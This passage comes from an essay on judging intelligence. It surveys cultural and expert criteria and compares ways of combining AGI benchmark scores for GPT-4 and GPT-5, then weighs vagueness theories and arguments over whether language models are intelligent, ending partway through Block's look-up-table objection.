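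Neisser could reply that a theory of intelligent performance has to start from some idea of which performances are intelligent. Sternberg himself observed that scientific theories of intelligence derive largely from the theorists' everyday ideas, so if those ideas are mistaken, the theories probably are too. Sternberg's *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984) defines intelligent behaviour in terms of purposefully adapting to, shaping and selecting environments that matter to one's life. He could not have determined by experiment whether to start there or with, say, abstract reasoning.

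The point about error is convincing for some criteria but not for others. People can be wrong about whether large heads go with good reasoning, and measuring heads and testing reasoning can correct them. It is much harder to see how everyone could be wrong that good reasoning counts towards intelligence. A judge can therefore use evidence to remove criteria that people include only as signs of something else, but has to rely on how people use the word "intelligent" for the rest.

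### Cultural differences and being smart

What people call intelligent varies between cultures. In a study published in 1974, the psychologist Mallory Wober found that the Baganda of Uganda tended to associate intelligence with mental order and thought of it as hard and persistent, while the Batoro, also of Uganda, associated it with some mental turmoil and thought of it as soft and yielding. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a Confucian tradition that emphasises benevolence and doing what is right, and a Taoist one that emphasises humility and self-knowledge. They report that researchers in modern Taiwan found five factors in people's conceptions of intelligence, including general thinking ability, skill with other people, asserting one's intellect and knowing when not to show it. They also say that many cultures do not share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that some are suspicious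 of work done very quickly. A judge from one of those cultures might count the speed of a language model's answers against it.

In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) uses this research to explain what people mean when they call someone smart, and argues that ideas of intelligence vary with ideas of success. In one American study, parents who emphasised achievement at school thought of intelligence mainly as analytical ability, while Latino parents, who put more emphasis on getting on with people, thought of it mainly as social competence. The Chewa of Zambia include obedience and cooperation in intelligence, because these help the whole community. The Luo of Kenya have four words for different kinds of intelligence, based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative.

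Sternberg's most striking example comes from the Kenyan village of Usenge, where more than 95% of the children have parasitic illnesses and many treat themselves with herbal medicines. He and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children knew these remedies. The scores did not correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and they correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the village school. Many families there do not particularly value formal schooling, and some people are reluctant to take a bookish child as an apprentice. An uncle may therefore call his niece smart for leaving school to learn a trade, a choice that a teacher from California would call foolish.

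A sceptic may suspect a translation problem. If a Chewa word covers obedience as well as cleverness, it may mean something closer to "good sense" than to "intelligence", and the Chewa and the Americans may be talking about different things. Curry replies that the ideas have something in common, because people in every culture that researchers have investigated care who is better at solving intellectual problems, though they differ over which problems matter. He therefore proposes that being smart means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person judging thinks are worth solving. This works as a reply only if obedience and cooperation are part of solving some problem, rather than separate virtues that the same word happens to cover.

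Surprisingly, this proposal implies that there are two facts, rather than one, about whether the child in Usenge is intelligent, and Curry accepts this. She is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher. On Curry's view, what a person can actually do still limits who counts as intelligent. The child really can treat an illness, whatever anyone thinks of the skill, and a person who could solve none of the uncle's problems would not be smart even for the uncle. Curry also rejects Sternberg's later view that intelligence is the ability to succeed by one's own standards, because the teacher is entitled to use standards that the child does not share.

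If both are right, though, it is hard to see what the uncle and the teacher are arguing about. They may agree on every test result but seem to dispute which problems are worth solving, and they can give each other reasons for their views. The uncle can point out that medicine keeps children alive, and the teacher that English may get them a job in Nairobi.

The proposal also looks rather like a classical definition, and the pocket calculator may be a counterexample, since it is much better than people at multiplication, which many people consider worth doing. Curry accepts that people share a thin idea of intelligence as skill at solving problems, but says they judge by fuller models, which may include true beliefs, sensible desires or persistence. A calculator fits the thin idea but hardly anyone's fuller model. This answer brings back the many criteria, and anyone using the thin idea must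 still specify which problems matter and whom to compare someone with. A chess program may beat every human but lose to most other programs, so whether it is good at chess depends on the comparison.

### What researchers count as intelligence

For judging machines, the opinions of people who study language, minds and computers may seem more useful than those of shoppers. Højer and colleagues gave their 303 respondents a list of criteria and asked which were relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", then which of these criteria the current systems lacked. They drew the list from a published collection of 72 definitions and added ideas from other work on minds and AI. The table gives, in shortened form, the ten criteria that came with working definitions.

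| Criterion | Meaning in the survey | Important | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | drawing logical inferences | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | solving specific problems in a familiar area | 74% | 32% |
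| Planning | anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | extracting and acting on useful information from the environment | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | reaching defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Respondents could also choose three criteria that they had to define for themselves. Understanding language was important to 57%, and 36% said it was lacking. The figures were 56% and 50% for creativity, and 35% and 63% for consciousness.

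The questionnaire used ChatGPT as its example. At the time of the survey, ChatGPT ran on OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1. The o1 model was an early example of a system trained to reason at length before answering, and some respondents may have barely used it. The column on what models lack therefore records opinions about systems that newer ones have surpassed. The column on what matters should stay accurate for longer, although people may stop valuing an ability once machines have it.

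The percentages don't measure how important respondents thought each criterion was. Each of the 86% who ticked generalization may have thought it essential or only slightly relevant, so the figure doesn't show that generalization deserves a weight of 86. A judge who has nothing better can still use the percentages as rough weights. However, generalization and adaptability have similar definitions, and respondents who ticked one tended to tick the other, with a correlation of 0.45, the strongest on the list. Giving both full weight probably counts much the same ability twice.

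The second column has a different problem, because an unticked box does not mean that a respondent thought the models had the ability. ChatGPT has no body, yet Højer and colleagues found that 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as lacking. Perhaps some of them saw no point in calling something lacking if they didn't think intelligence needed it.

A prepared list also affects what people say. Social competence was one of the three main groups in the public's ratings in 1981, but it is not among the criteria in the table. When Højer and colleagues invited respondents to add missing criteria, 35 did so, and social and emotional traits were prominent among their suggestions. More people might have chosen such traits if the list had included them.

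Among respondents, 29% called current language models intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. About 56% of students called current models intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed, even though respondents chose similar criteria across career stages. The students and senior researchers therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about what the models could do, or how much ability was enough to count as intelligent, rather than about what intelligence involves.

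Højer and colleagues also showed respondents a list of living and artificial things and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose adult humans. Language models got more votes than amoebas or any other kind of artificial system, but fewer than ants. Respondents weren't asked to compare the items, so this means only that more of them were willing to call ants intelligent at all. A respondent might think that ants have a little intelligence and language models have none, or might use the word only for living things.

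The result is still hard to reconcile with the table. An ant colony handles its surroundings well, but individual ants are not known for logical inference, and few people would expect an ant to cope with a new type of task. If reasoning and generalization decided people's judgments, ants should have done worse. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use the word differently for different things. Being alive, having a body and acting for oneself may influence people's judgments more than they report when they tick boxes. Asking people for their criteria might therefore produce a different list from inferring the criteria from their judgments, as Rosch and Mervis did for furniture and fruit.

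### Choices for the person who has to judge

A judge who takes criteria from this research must first decide whose list to use. Linn (1989) observes that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that this often causes confusion. Suppose a customer-service program scores 9 out of 10 for verbal ability, 7 for social competence and 5 for practical problem solving. These are the public's three criteria, and weighted equally they give it 21 points out of 30. If it scores 5 for reasoning and 4 each for generalization and adaptability, the researchers' top three, it gets only 13. With a pass mark of 15, the program would count as intelligent by the public's list but not by the researchers'. Members of the public who read an advertisement will probably take "intelligent" in its everyday sense, whereas engineers choosing a program for unfamiliar tasks need to know about generalization.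 In either case the judge should name the list, because readers cannot tell from the word "intelligent" alone which one was used.

The list may describe an ideal or a typical intelligent person. Sternberg asked about an ideal, and people's answers included a high IQ and a thorough grasp of mathematics or good spatial ability. Many intelligent adults have none of these. A threshold close to the ideal would exclude them, which is a good reason not to apply it to machines either. Descriptions of people respondents know, like those from Joensuu, give a more realistic standard for deciding whether something is intelligent at all, although they also reflect respondents' habits in choosing examples.

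For anything other than a person, the judge must also choose between human criteria and ones that do not depend on the species. "Converses well" excludes every crow. "Exchanges useful information with others" could include crows, but it also includes honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find food. A judge who broadens a criterion to include a favoured animal or program must accept whatever else meets it. Human criteria are reasonable when a machine will replace a person in a particular job, but they are poor for comparing a crow with an octopus, since both would fail for reasons unrelated to how well they think.

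Finally, the judge must decide whether behaviour is enough or whether the process behind it matters too. Neisser and Curry both make intelligence depend on what someone does or can do, not on a particular mechanism. They can still require more than one good performance. A student who has memorised the answers to an exam may get the same mark as one who worked them out, but a new set of questions will usually separate them. The choice between behaviour and process makes a difference when no further behaviour would separate the two cases. Some of the researchers who ticked consciousness may think that a machine could do everything an intelligent person does and still lack something essential. A judge who agrees with them has to say what would count as evidence of it, and should apply the same standard to people and machines.

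## Combining the criteria into one score

Aggregation means using a rule to turn something's scores on the separate criteria into one overall score. The rule for the crow and the spam filter added up weights, but it allowed only a yes or no for each criterion. Most abilities come in degrees, so the judge also has to decide whether being very good at one thing makes up for being bad at another.

### A trial calculation from the researchers' survey

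The survey by Højer and colleagues supplies numbers to practise on. Let the weight of each criterion be the share of researchers who called it important, and let the score of language models be the share who did not call it lacking. Generalization, for example, gets a weight of 0.86 and a score of 0.46, because 54% of respondents said that models lacked it. With *w* for the weights and *s* for the scores, the overall score is the weighted average:

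(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

For all ten criteria this is 3.42/6.61, or about 0.52. For the top three alone (generalization, adaptability and reasoning) it is 1.11/2.52, or about 0.44. If the threshold is one half, language models count as intelligent on the long list but not on the short one, although both scores use the same people's answers. The models do better on the long list because it includes problem solving and goal achievement, on which they score 0.68. The weights hardly matter here, since counting all the criteria equally still gives 0.52 and 0.44. But adding a single criterion can move the result across the threshold. The five most popular criteria give 0.51, and adding planning, the sixth, lowers this to 0.49.

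These figures are a poor basis for deciding whether language models are intelligent, because they measure how many researchers hold an opinion rather than how able the models are. If every researcher thought that models planned nine-tenths as well as people but that this wasn't good enough, they would all tick planning as lacking, and the models would score 0 for it. The models also score 0.47 for embodiment, which they plainly lack, because so many respondents left that box unticked. Correcting this score to 0 lowers the total for all ten criteria from 0.52 to 0.50.

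### Ten abilities, ten points each

A more serious calculation starts from tests of what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones, based on more than a century of factor analysis of test results. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time follow the same theory.

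The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The 10 points for each are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for instance, finding the rule behind a set of examples is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to an unstated rule are worth 1 each. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models.

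| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
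| Memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These results are from 2025, and newer models are much more capable. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on other tests do not supply the missing scores. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. It adds that nobody had directly tested the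 model on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

The mathematics result would not add to GPT-5's total, because GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics. The score for each ability is capped at roughly the level of a well-educated adult who has mastered the tested skills, so a system cannot make up for a weakness in one ability by exceeding that level in another. Without the cap, a pocket calculator could earn a high total from arithmetic alone.

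### Whether strengths make up for gaps

GPT-5's total of 57 is its average score across the ten abilities, if each is scored out of 100. Other ways of combining the same scores give very different results.

| Rule | Calculation | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add the ten scores and divide by ten | 27 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 0 | 0 |
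| Minimum | take the lowest score | 0 | 0 |
| Count | count the abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Each rule fits a different idea of intelligence. Suppose something scores 90 out of 100 for reasoning and 10 for memory. Its arithmetic mean is 50, the same as if it had scored 50 for both. A point gained on one ability cancels a point lost on the other, which makes sense if intelligence is a total amount of ability, however unevenly it is spread. The geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. Under this rule, a weakness lowers the score more than an equally large strength raises it, and a 0 on either ability makes the combined score 0. This suits the idea that abilities depend on one another, since nobody can reason about facts they have forgotten. The minimum is 10. Under this rule, strengths can't make up for a weakness, so intelligence means being at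 least adequate at everything. Counting the abilities that reach a pass mark treats intelligence as breadth and ignores how far above or below the mark each score is.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the minimum score better than the average they use. They warn that a system could total 90% and still score 0 for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

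But people with amnesia can be intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he still scored above average on an intelligence test. A rule that gave him 0 for intelligence would be wrong. A strict rule might be right for judging whether he could live independently, which he could not. A buyer who needs a program to learn a job over several months also has good reason to use a strict rule, even if the program is intelligent in the ordinary sense.

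In practice, a model's strengths can also make up for its gaps. People who use language models often supply a very long text at the start of a task so that the model doesn't have to remember earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They object that long texts are expensive to process and overload the model's attention, and that the method fails for tasks that build up weeks of material. If they are right, the arithmetic mean is too generous for long tasks but may be about right for short ones.

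Strict rules also have a technical weakness, which is that a tiny increase from zero can change the combined score enormously. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would have been 39 instead of 0. With a score of 10, it would have been 49, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by only 1 point. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the memory storage of current models as "near 0%", so the difference between a geometric mean of 0 and one of 39 may be due to rounding.

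A minimum rule would also rate many people poorly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a different list of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. It recommends testing a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. It doesn't propose an overall score, but it says that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, a standard that many people would also fail to meet.

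Most people would fail a standard that required above-median scores on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, only about one person in eleven would. The standard may be good for finding weaknesses, but it would be a poor threshold for intelligence.

The choice between averages and minimums comes up again when a system attempts the same kind of task several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, each in four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single tries. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four versions. The single-try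 score is a better guide to what a model can do at all, but the consistency score matters more to someone who will rely on the model every day.

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum of ten scores can each be 100 only if all ten scores are 100, so the rules can give different results only for systems that fall short of a perfect score. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 for AGI, so their proposal amounts to a classical definition.

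### Averaging over the rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean hides severe weaknesses, and proposes a measure that combines lenient and strict rules. It uses a family of averages that mathematicians call generalized means. For *n* scores and a number *p*, the mean is

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As *p* falls without limit, the mean approaches the lowest score. For scores of 90 and 10, the mean drops from 50 at *p* = 1 to 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1. If both scores were 50, the mean would be 50 for every *p*.

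Fourati's coherence measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

For scores of 90 and 10, the measure is about 31. The more uneven the scores, the further it falls below the arithmetic mean. On the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5, not 57, but this makes little difference. A system with full marks on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth would get about 38, although its arithmetic mean is 90.

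Fourati replaces each score of 0 with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero, and so reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. The 16 is consistent with a replacement of one millionth of full marks. A replacement of one thousandth would have given about 31, so the result depends mostly on an arbitrary choice.

The coherence measure is less sensitive to that choice, but it still depends heavily on one weak ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for memory storage and the same as GPT-5 for reasoning, seeing and everything else on the list. By the formula above, its coherence would be about 54, more than twice GPT-5's. Fourati takes such jumps to show that even modest improvements in the weakest ability can make a system much more coherent. That would be true if memory were holding back all the other abilities, but using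 the formula means assuming this without testing it.

As outside support, Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set might have given 58%.

A better argument for the measure is that averaging over many rules avoids the faults of both the minimum and the arithmetic mean. The minimum would not show any of GPT-5's progress over GPT-4, because both have a 0 on at least one criterion, and the arithmetic mean would let a system reach 90 with no lasting memory. But the measure does not express any single idea of intelligence, and the range from −1 to 1 is itself a choice. Fourati accepts that no one number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends looking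 at the whole curve of *M*ₚ.

The measure also depends on which abilities are on the list. Fourati applied it to 17 standard tests of AI systems, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67, only about 5 points below its arithmetic mean. None of those tests checks whether a model keeps what it learns from one session to the next, so no score of 0 pulled the result down. Fourati also points out that leaving essential abilities off the list affects the result.

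The result also depends on how one calculates each of the ten scores, because these are totals too. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning includes a 0 for adapting to an unstated rule, a part worth only 1 of the 10 points. Combining the parts of reasoning with a geometric mean lowers the 70 to 19, or to 5 if all the parts count equally. Anyone who thinks strengths should not make up for gaps has to decide whether this applies within abilities as well as between them.

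### The dispute over equal weights

All these rules weight the ten abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that some gaps matter more than others. With equal weights, a 0 for memory storage counts the same as a 0 for speed. But a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that cannot store memories cannot build on its experience.

Reynolds would give more weight to the abilities that are more central to intelligence. The weight of an ability is

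*w* = *λg* + (1 − *λ*)*d*,

where *g* measures how closely the ability is tied, in people, to whatever different mental tests have in common, and *d* is an estimate of how much other abilities depend on it. Both are scaled so that they add up to 1 across the ten abilities. He sets *λ* between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more than the estimate. As an example he gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed.

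Applied to the scores in the table, these weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 64, even though Reynolds had complained that equal weights gave too much credit to systems that can't store memories. The total rises because his weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7% and give more to knowledge, mathematics and writing, at which GPT-5 excels. He offers these weights only as a starting point, which experiments on AI systems should correct. Raising the weight of memory storage directly would address his worry better. If the other nine abilities share the remaining weight equally, storage needs more than 21% to bring GPT-5 below 50.

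Equal weights are simple, anyone can check them, and nobody can adjust them to favour a particular system. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In arguing for unequal weights, Reynolds takes much of his evidence from correlations among people. Reasoning may be central in people because of how human brains develop, and it may play a different part in a machine. Until someone measures the part it plays in machines, using equal weights avoids assuming that they are like people.

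But equal weights amount to a strong claim, as Reynolds says, that every ability matters equally. An ability's weight also depends on how one divides the list. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, planning is worth 1 point, and so is drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Memory storage and memory retrieval count separately, but Reynolds notes that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory puts both in one broad ability. If we merge them and give nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5's arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61, and its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54 because averaging storage with retrieval removes the 0.

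Reynolds suggests keeping the equal-weight score but publishing it next to a range of scores with other weights. If the scores are close, the choice of weights makes little difference, but if they are far apart, readers learn that the profile is uneven and that the weights matter.

### Testing whether a verdict survives

Anyone can run a similar check with a spreadsheet. The first step is to set the threshold before looking at the results. The next is to decide which weights would be reasonable and find the lowest and highest totals they allow. Giving the largest weights to the abilities with the lowest scores produces the lowest total, and giving them to the abilities with the highest scores produces the highest. The last step is to try a stricter rule and a different division of the list.

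Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100, and any weight between 5% and 15% is reasonable for each ability. (The threshold is only for illustration. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100.)

| Rule and weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 27 | 57 |
| Arithmetic mean, Reynolds's weights | 30 | 64 |
| Arithmetic mean, storage and retrieval merged | 28 | 61 |
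| Arithmetic mean, least favourable weights | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, most favourable weights | 38.5 | 70.5 |
| Fourati's coherence measure | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 scores below 50 in every row, so people who disagree about weights and rules can still agree that it falls short. GPT-5 scores above 50 in four rows and below 50 in three. Its arithmetic mean stays between 52 and 62 if each weight is between 8% and 12%, so small disagreements about weights do not change the verdict. Larger disagreements do, and so does the belief that strengths cannot make up for gaps.

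When a verdict changes like this, the judge should say which choice it depends on. For GPT-5, it depends mostly on how much the judge thinks the lack of lasting memory matters. A teacher who wants help marking a single essay can reasonably ignore the 0 for memory storage. A company that wants an assistant to learn its customers' habits over a year should make memory storage a separate requirement, because the company couldn't tell from any total whether the assistant can do that.

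## Deciding a borderline case: are language models intelligent?

GPT-5 passed the threshold under some reasonable rules and missed it under others, and no further test of GPT-5 would show which rule is right. Philosophers have studied cases like this since ancient Greece, usually through the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from a million grains, which are obviously a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

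The same puzzle arises for language models. Suppose a laboratory saves a copy of a model after every minute of training. The first copy prints random letters, and the last can discuss philosophy. No single minute seems to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one. But if none does, and the first copy is unintelligent, then the last copy is unintelligent too.

### Four responses to vagueness

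Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that there is a sharp line but nobody knows where it is. On this view, one particular minute of training takes the model from not intelligent to intelligent. This keeps ordinary logic, since every copy either is intelligent or isn't. But it is hard to see what could put the line at one minute rather than the next, since nothing in how people use the word "intelligent" does. The view also doesn't help a judge, who cannot find the line.

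Others hold that a sentence can be true to a degree. "This copy is intelligent" might be 0.2 true after a week of training and 0.8 true after three months, which fits Hampton's finding that membership of a category rises gradually. But nothing seems to make 0.8 correct and 0.79 a mistake. Another problem is that, on the usual rule, a sentence with "and" is only as true as its less true part. If "this copy is intelligent" is half true, then "this copy is intelligent and it is not intelligent" is also half true, although it looks like a contradiction.

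Supervaluationists call a sentence true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and false only if it is false on every one. The spreadsheet check on GPT-4 and GPT-5 used this rule. GPT-4 missed the threshold in every row, so the claim that it reached the threshold was false, while the same claim about GPT-5 was neither true nor false. The rule gives a strange result for the saved copies. Every acceptable way of drawing the line picks out some minute that makes the difference, so it is true that there is such a minute, but it is not true of any particular minute that it makes the difference. People may also disagree about which lines are acceptable.

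Finally, one can draw a line for a particular purpose. A school might let a program mark essays if it agrees with experienced teachers 95 times out of 100. This settles whether the school will use the program, but not whether the program is intelligent. For someone who has to judge intelligence, the supervaluationist method is the best place to start, because it shows which verdicts hold on every reasonable way of drawing the line. When no verdict does, a line drawn for a purpose at least allows a decision.

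### When a word meets a new kind of thing

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, described a further difficulty in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but one day grows to a gigantic size. People who use the word "cat" competently have never decided whether it would cover such a creature, because they never expected to meet one. Waismann called this "open texture". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, asking whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. A vague word like "heap" already has doubtful cases, which a more exact rule could settle. Open texture is the possibility of doubtful cases that nobody has thought of yet, so no rule can remove it entirely.

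"Intelligent" developed as a word for people and animals. In people, fluent speech comes with a body, a childhood and a continuous memory, so nobody had to decide which of these mattered for intelligence. Language models have the speech without the rest. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could communicate with us.

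A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, compares the question to meeting aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People might argue for ever about whether this is a game, and the commenter thinks they would do better to invent new categories. New categories may well help researchers, but people will go on asking whether the models are intelligent, and they can give reasons for extending the old word. For example, people extended "mail" to messages sent by computer because these also go from a sender to an address, though they involve no paper.

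### The argument from clear cases

The best-known recent argument for calling language models intelligent doesn't depend on a sharp boundary. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But they concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they rely on paradigm cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being far better than people at arithmetic.

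Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Nobody knows everything or can do every task, so general intelligence does not require perfection or universal mastery. It does not require a human kind of brain or more than human ability either.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. Language models give us evidence of the same kind, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
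5. By the standard we apply to people, then, language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson's account for the university sets out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues held that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair.

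The demand for equal standards is the best part of the argument. Critics often point out that language models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept, but Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master is just as good whether they took ten years to learn or one.

The choice of paradigm cases is a weaker point. A person differs from a calculator in many ways, including breadth, being alive, having goals and learning from mistakes, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. Chen and colleagues choose breadth and depth, and say that what counts as sufficient is "anchored by paradigm cases" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). But a good encyclopedia has both, and nobody calls it intelligent.

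Chen and colleagues' conclusion is also stronger than the claim that language models are intelligent. If it is true, the models are certainly intelligent. But a crow may be intelligent without being able to do most of what people can do, so the models may be intelligent even if the conclusion is false.

### Bodies and goals

Some critics think that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that Hawking had a body and chose his own goals. He adds that people who stress the body usually mean that intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. He also says that many of them gladly call an octopus intelligent, so they are hardly biased towards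 humans. Daniel Story argues that the radio alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence, if general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans do and some of those tasks involve controlling movement.

The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues from infant development that the body matters. Infants learn through touch, movement and imitation, and these experiences ground their later abstract reasoning. This is good evidence about how people learn to reason, but it doesn't settle whether something else could learn differently. Conner's point about feedback is harder to dismiss, though a program can also get feedback, for example by running code it has written and reading the error messages.

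Another objection is that the models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that the models usually act only when someone gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions only when people asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports replies that people believed the oracle had purposes of its own and chose to wait. On this view, a system that gets all its goals from its user is a tool, and the general intelligence belongs to the user, who decides what is worth doing.

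That seems too strict. A research assistant who works only on assigned questions may be brilliant, and it shows in how they break a question into parts and notice when an approach has failed. Models that reason at length also set themselves subgoals and return to them when they reach a dead end. Another commenter in the same discussion adds that companies have good reasons not to sell models with unpredictable goals, so the models' passivity may be a product decision more than a limit of the technology. Choosing one's own goals may matter a great deal for responsibility, but it seems different from skill in reaching them.

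### A machine that looks up its answers

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a more fundamental objection on both blogs. Chen and colleagues judge the models by their output, but Maudlin argues that we should also consider how they produce it. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, good answers from an unaided person are strong evidence of intelligence, because we know the person has a human brain and is doing roughly what we do. The same answers from a machine that engineers built to produce human-like text are weaker evidence. Maudlin denies that this is bias, since it only takes account of everything we know.

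To show that output is not enough, he mentions a giant look-up table. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described such a machine in detail. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. His machine works like this:

1. Consider every series of sentences that people could type within an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite, though enormous, number of these series.
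2. A large and clever team picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The team records all these conversations on tape.
4. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

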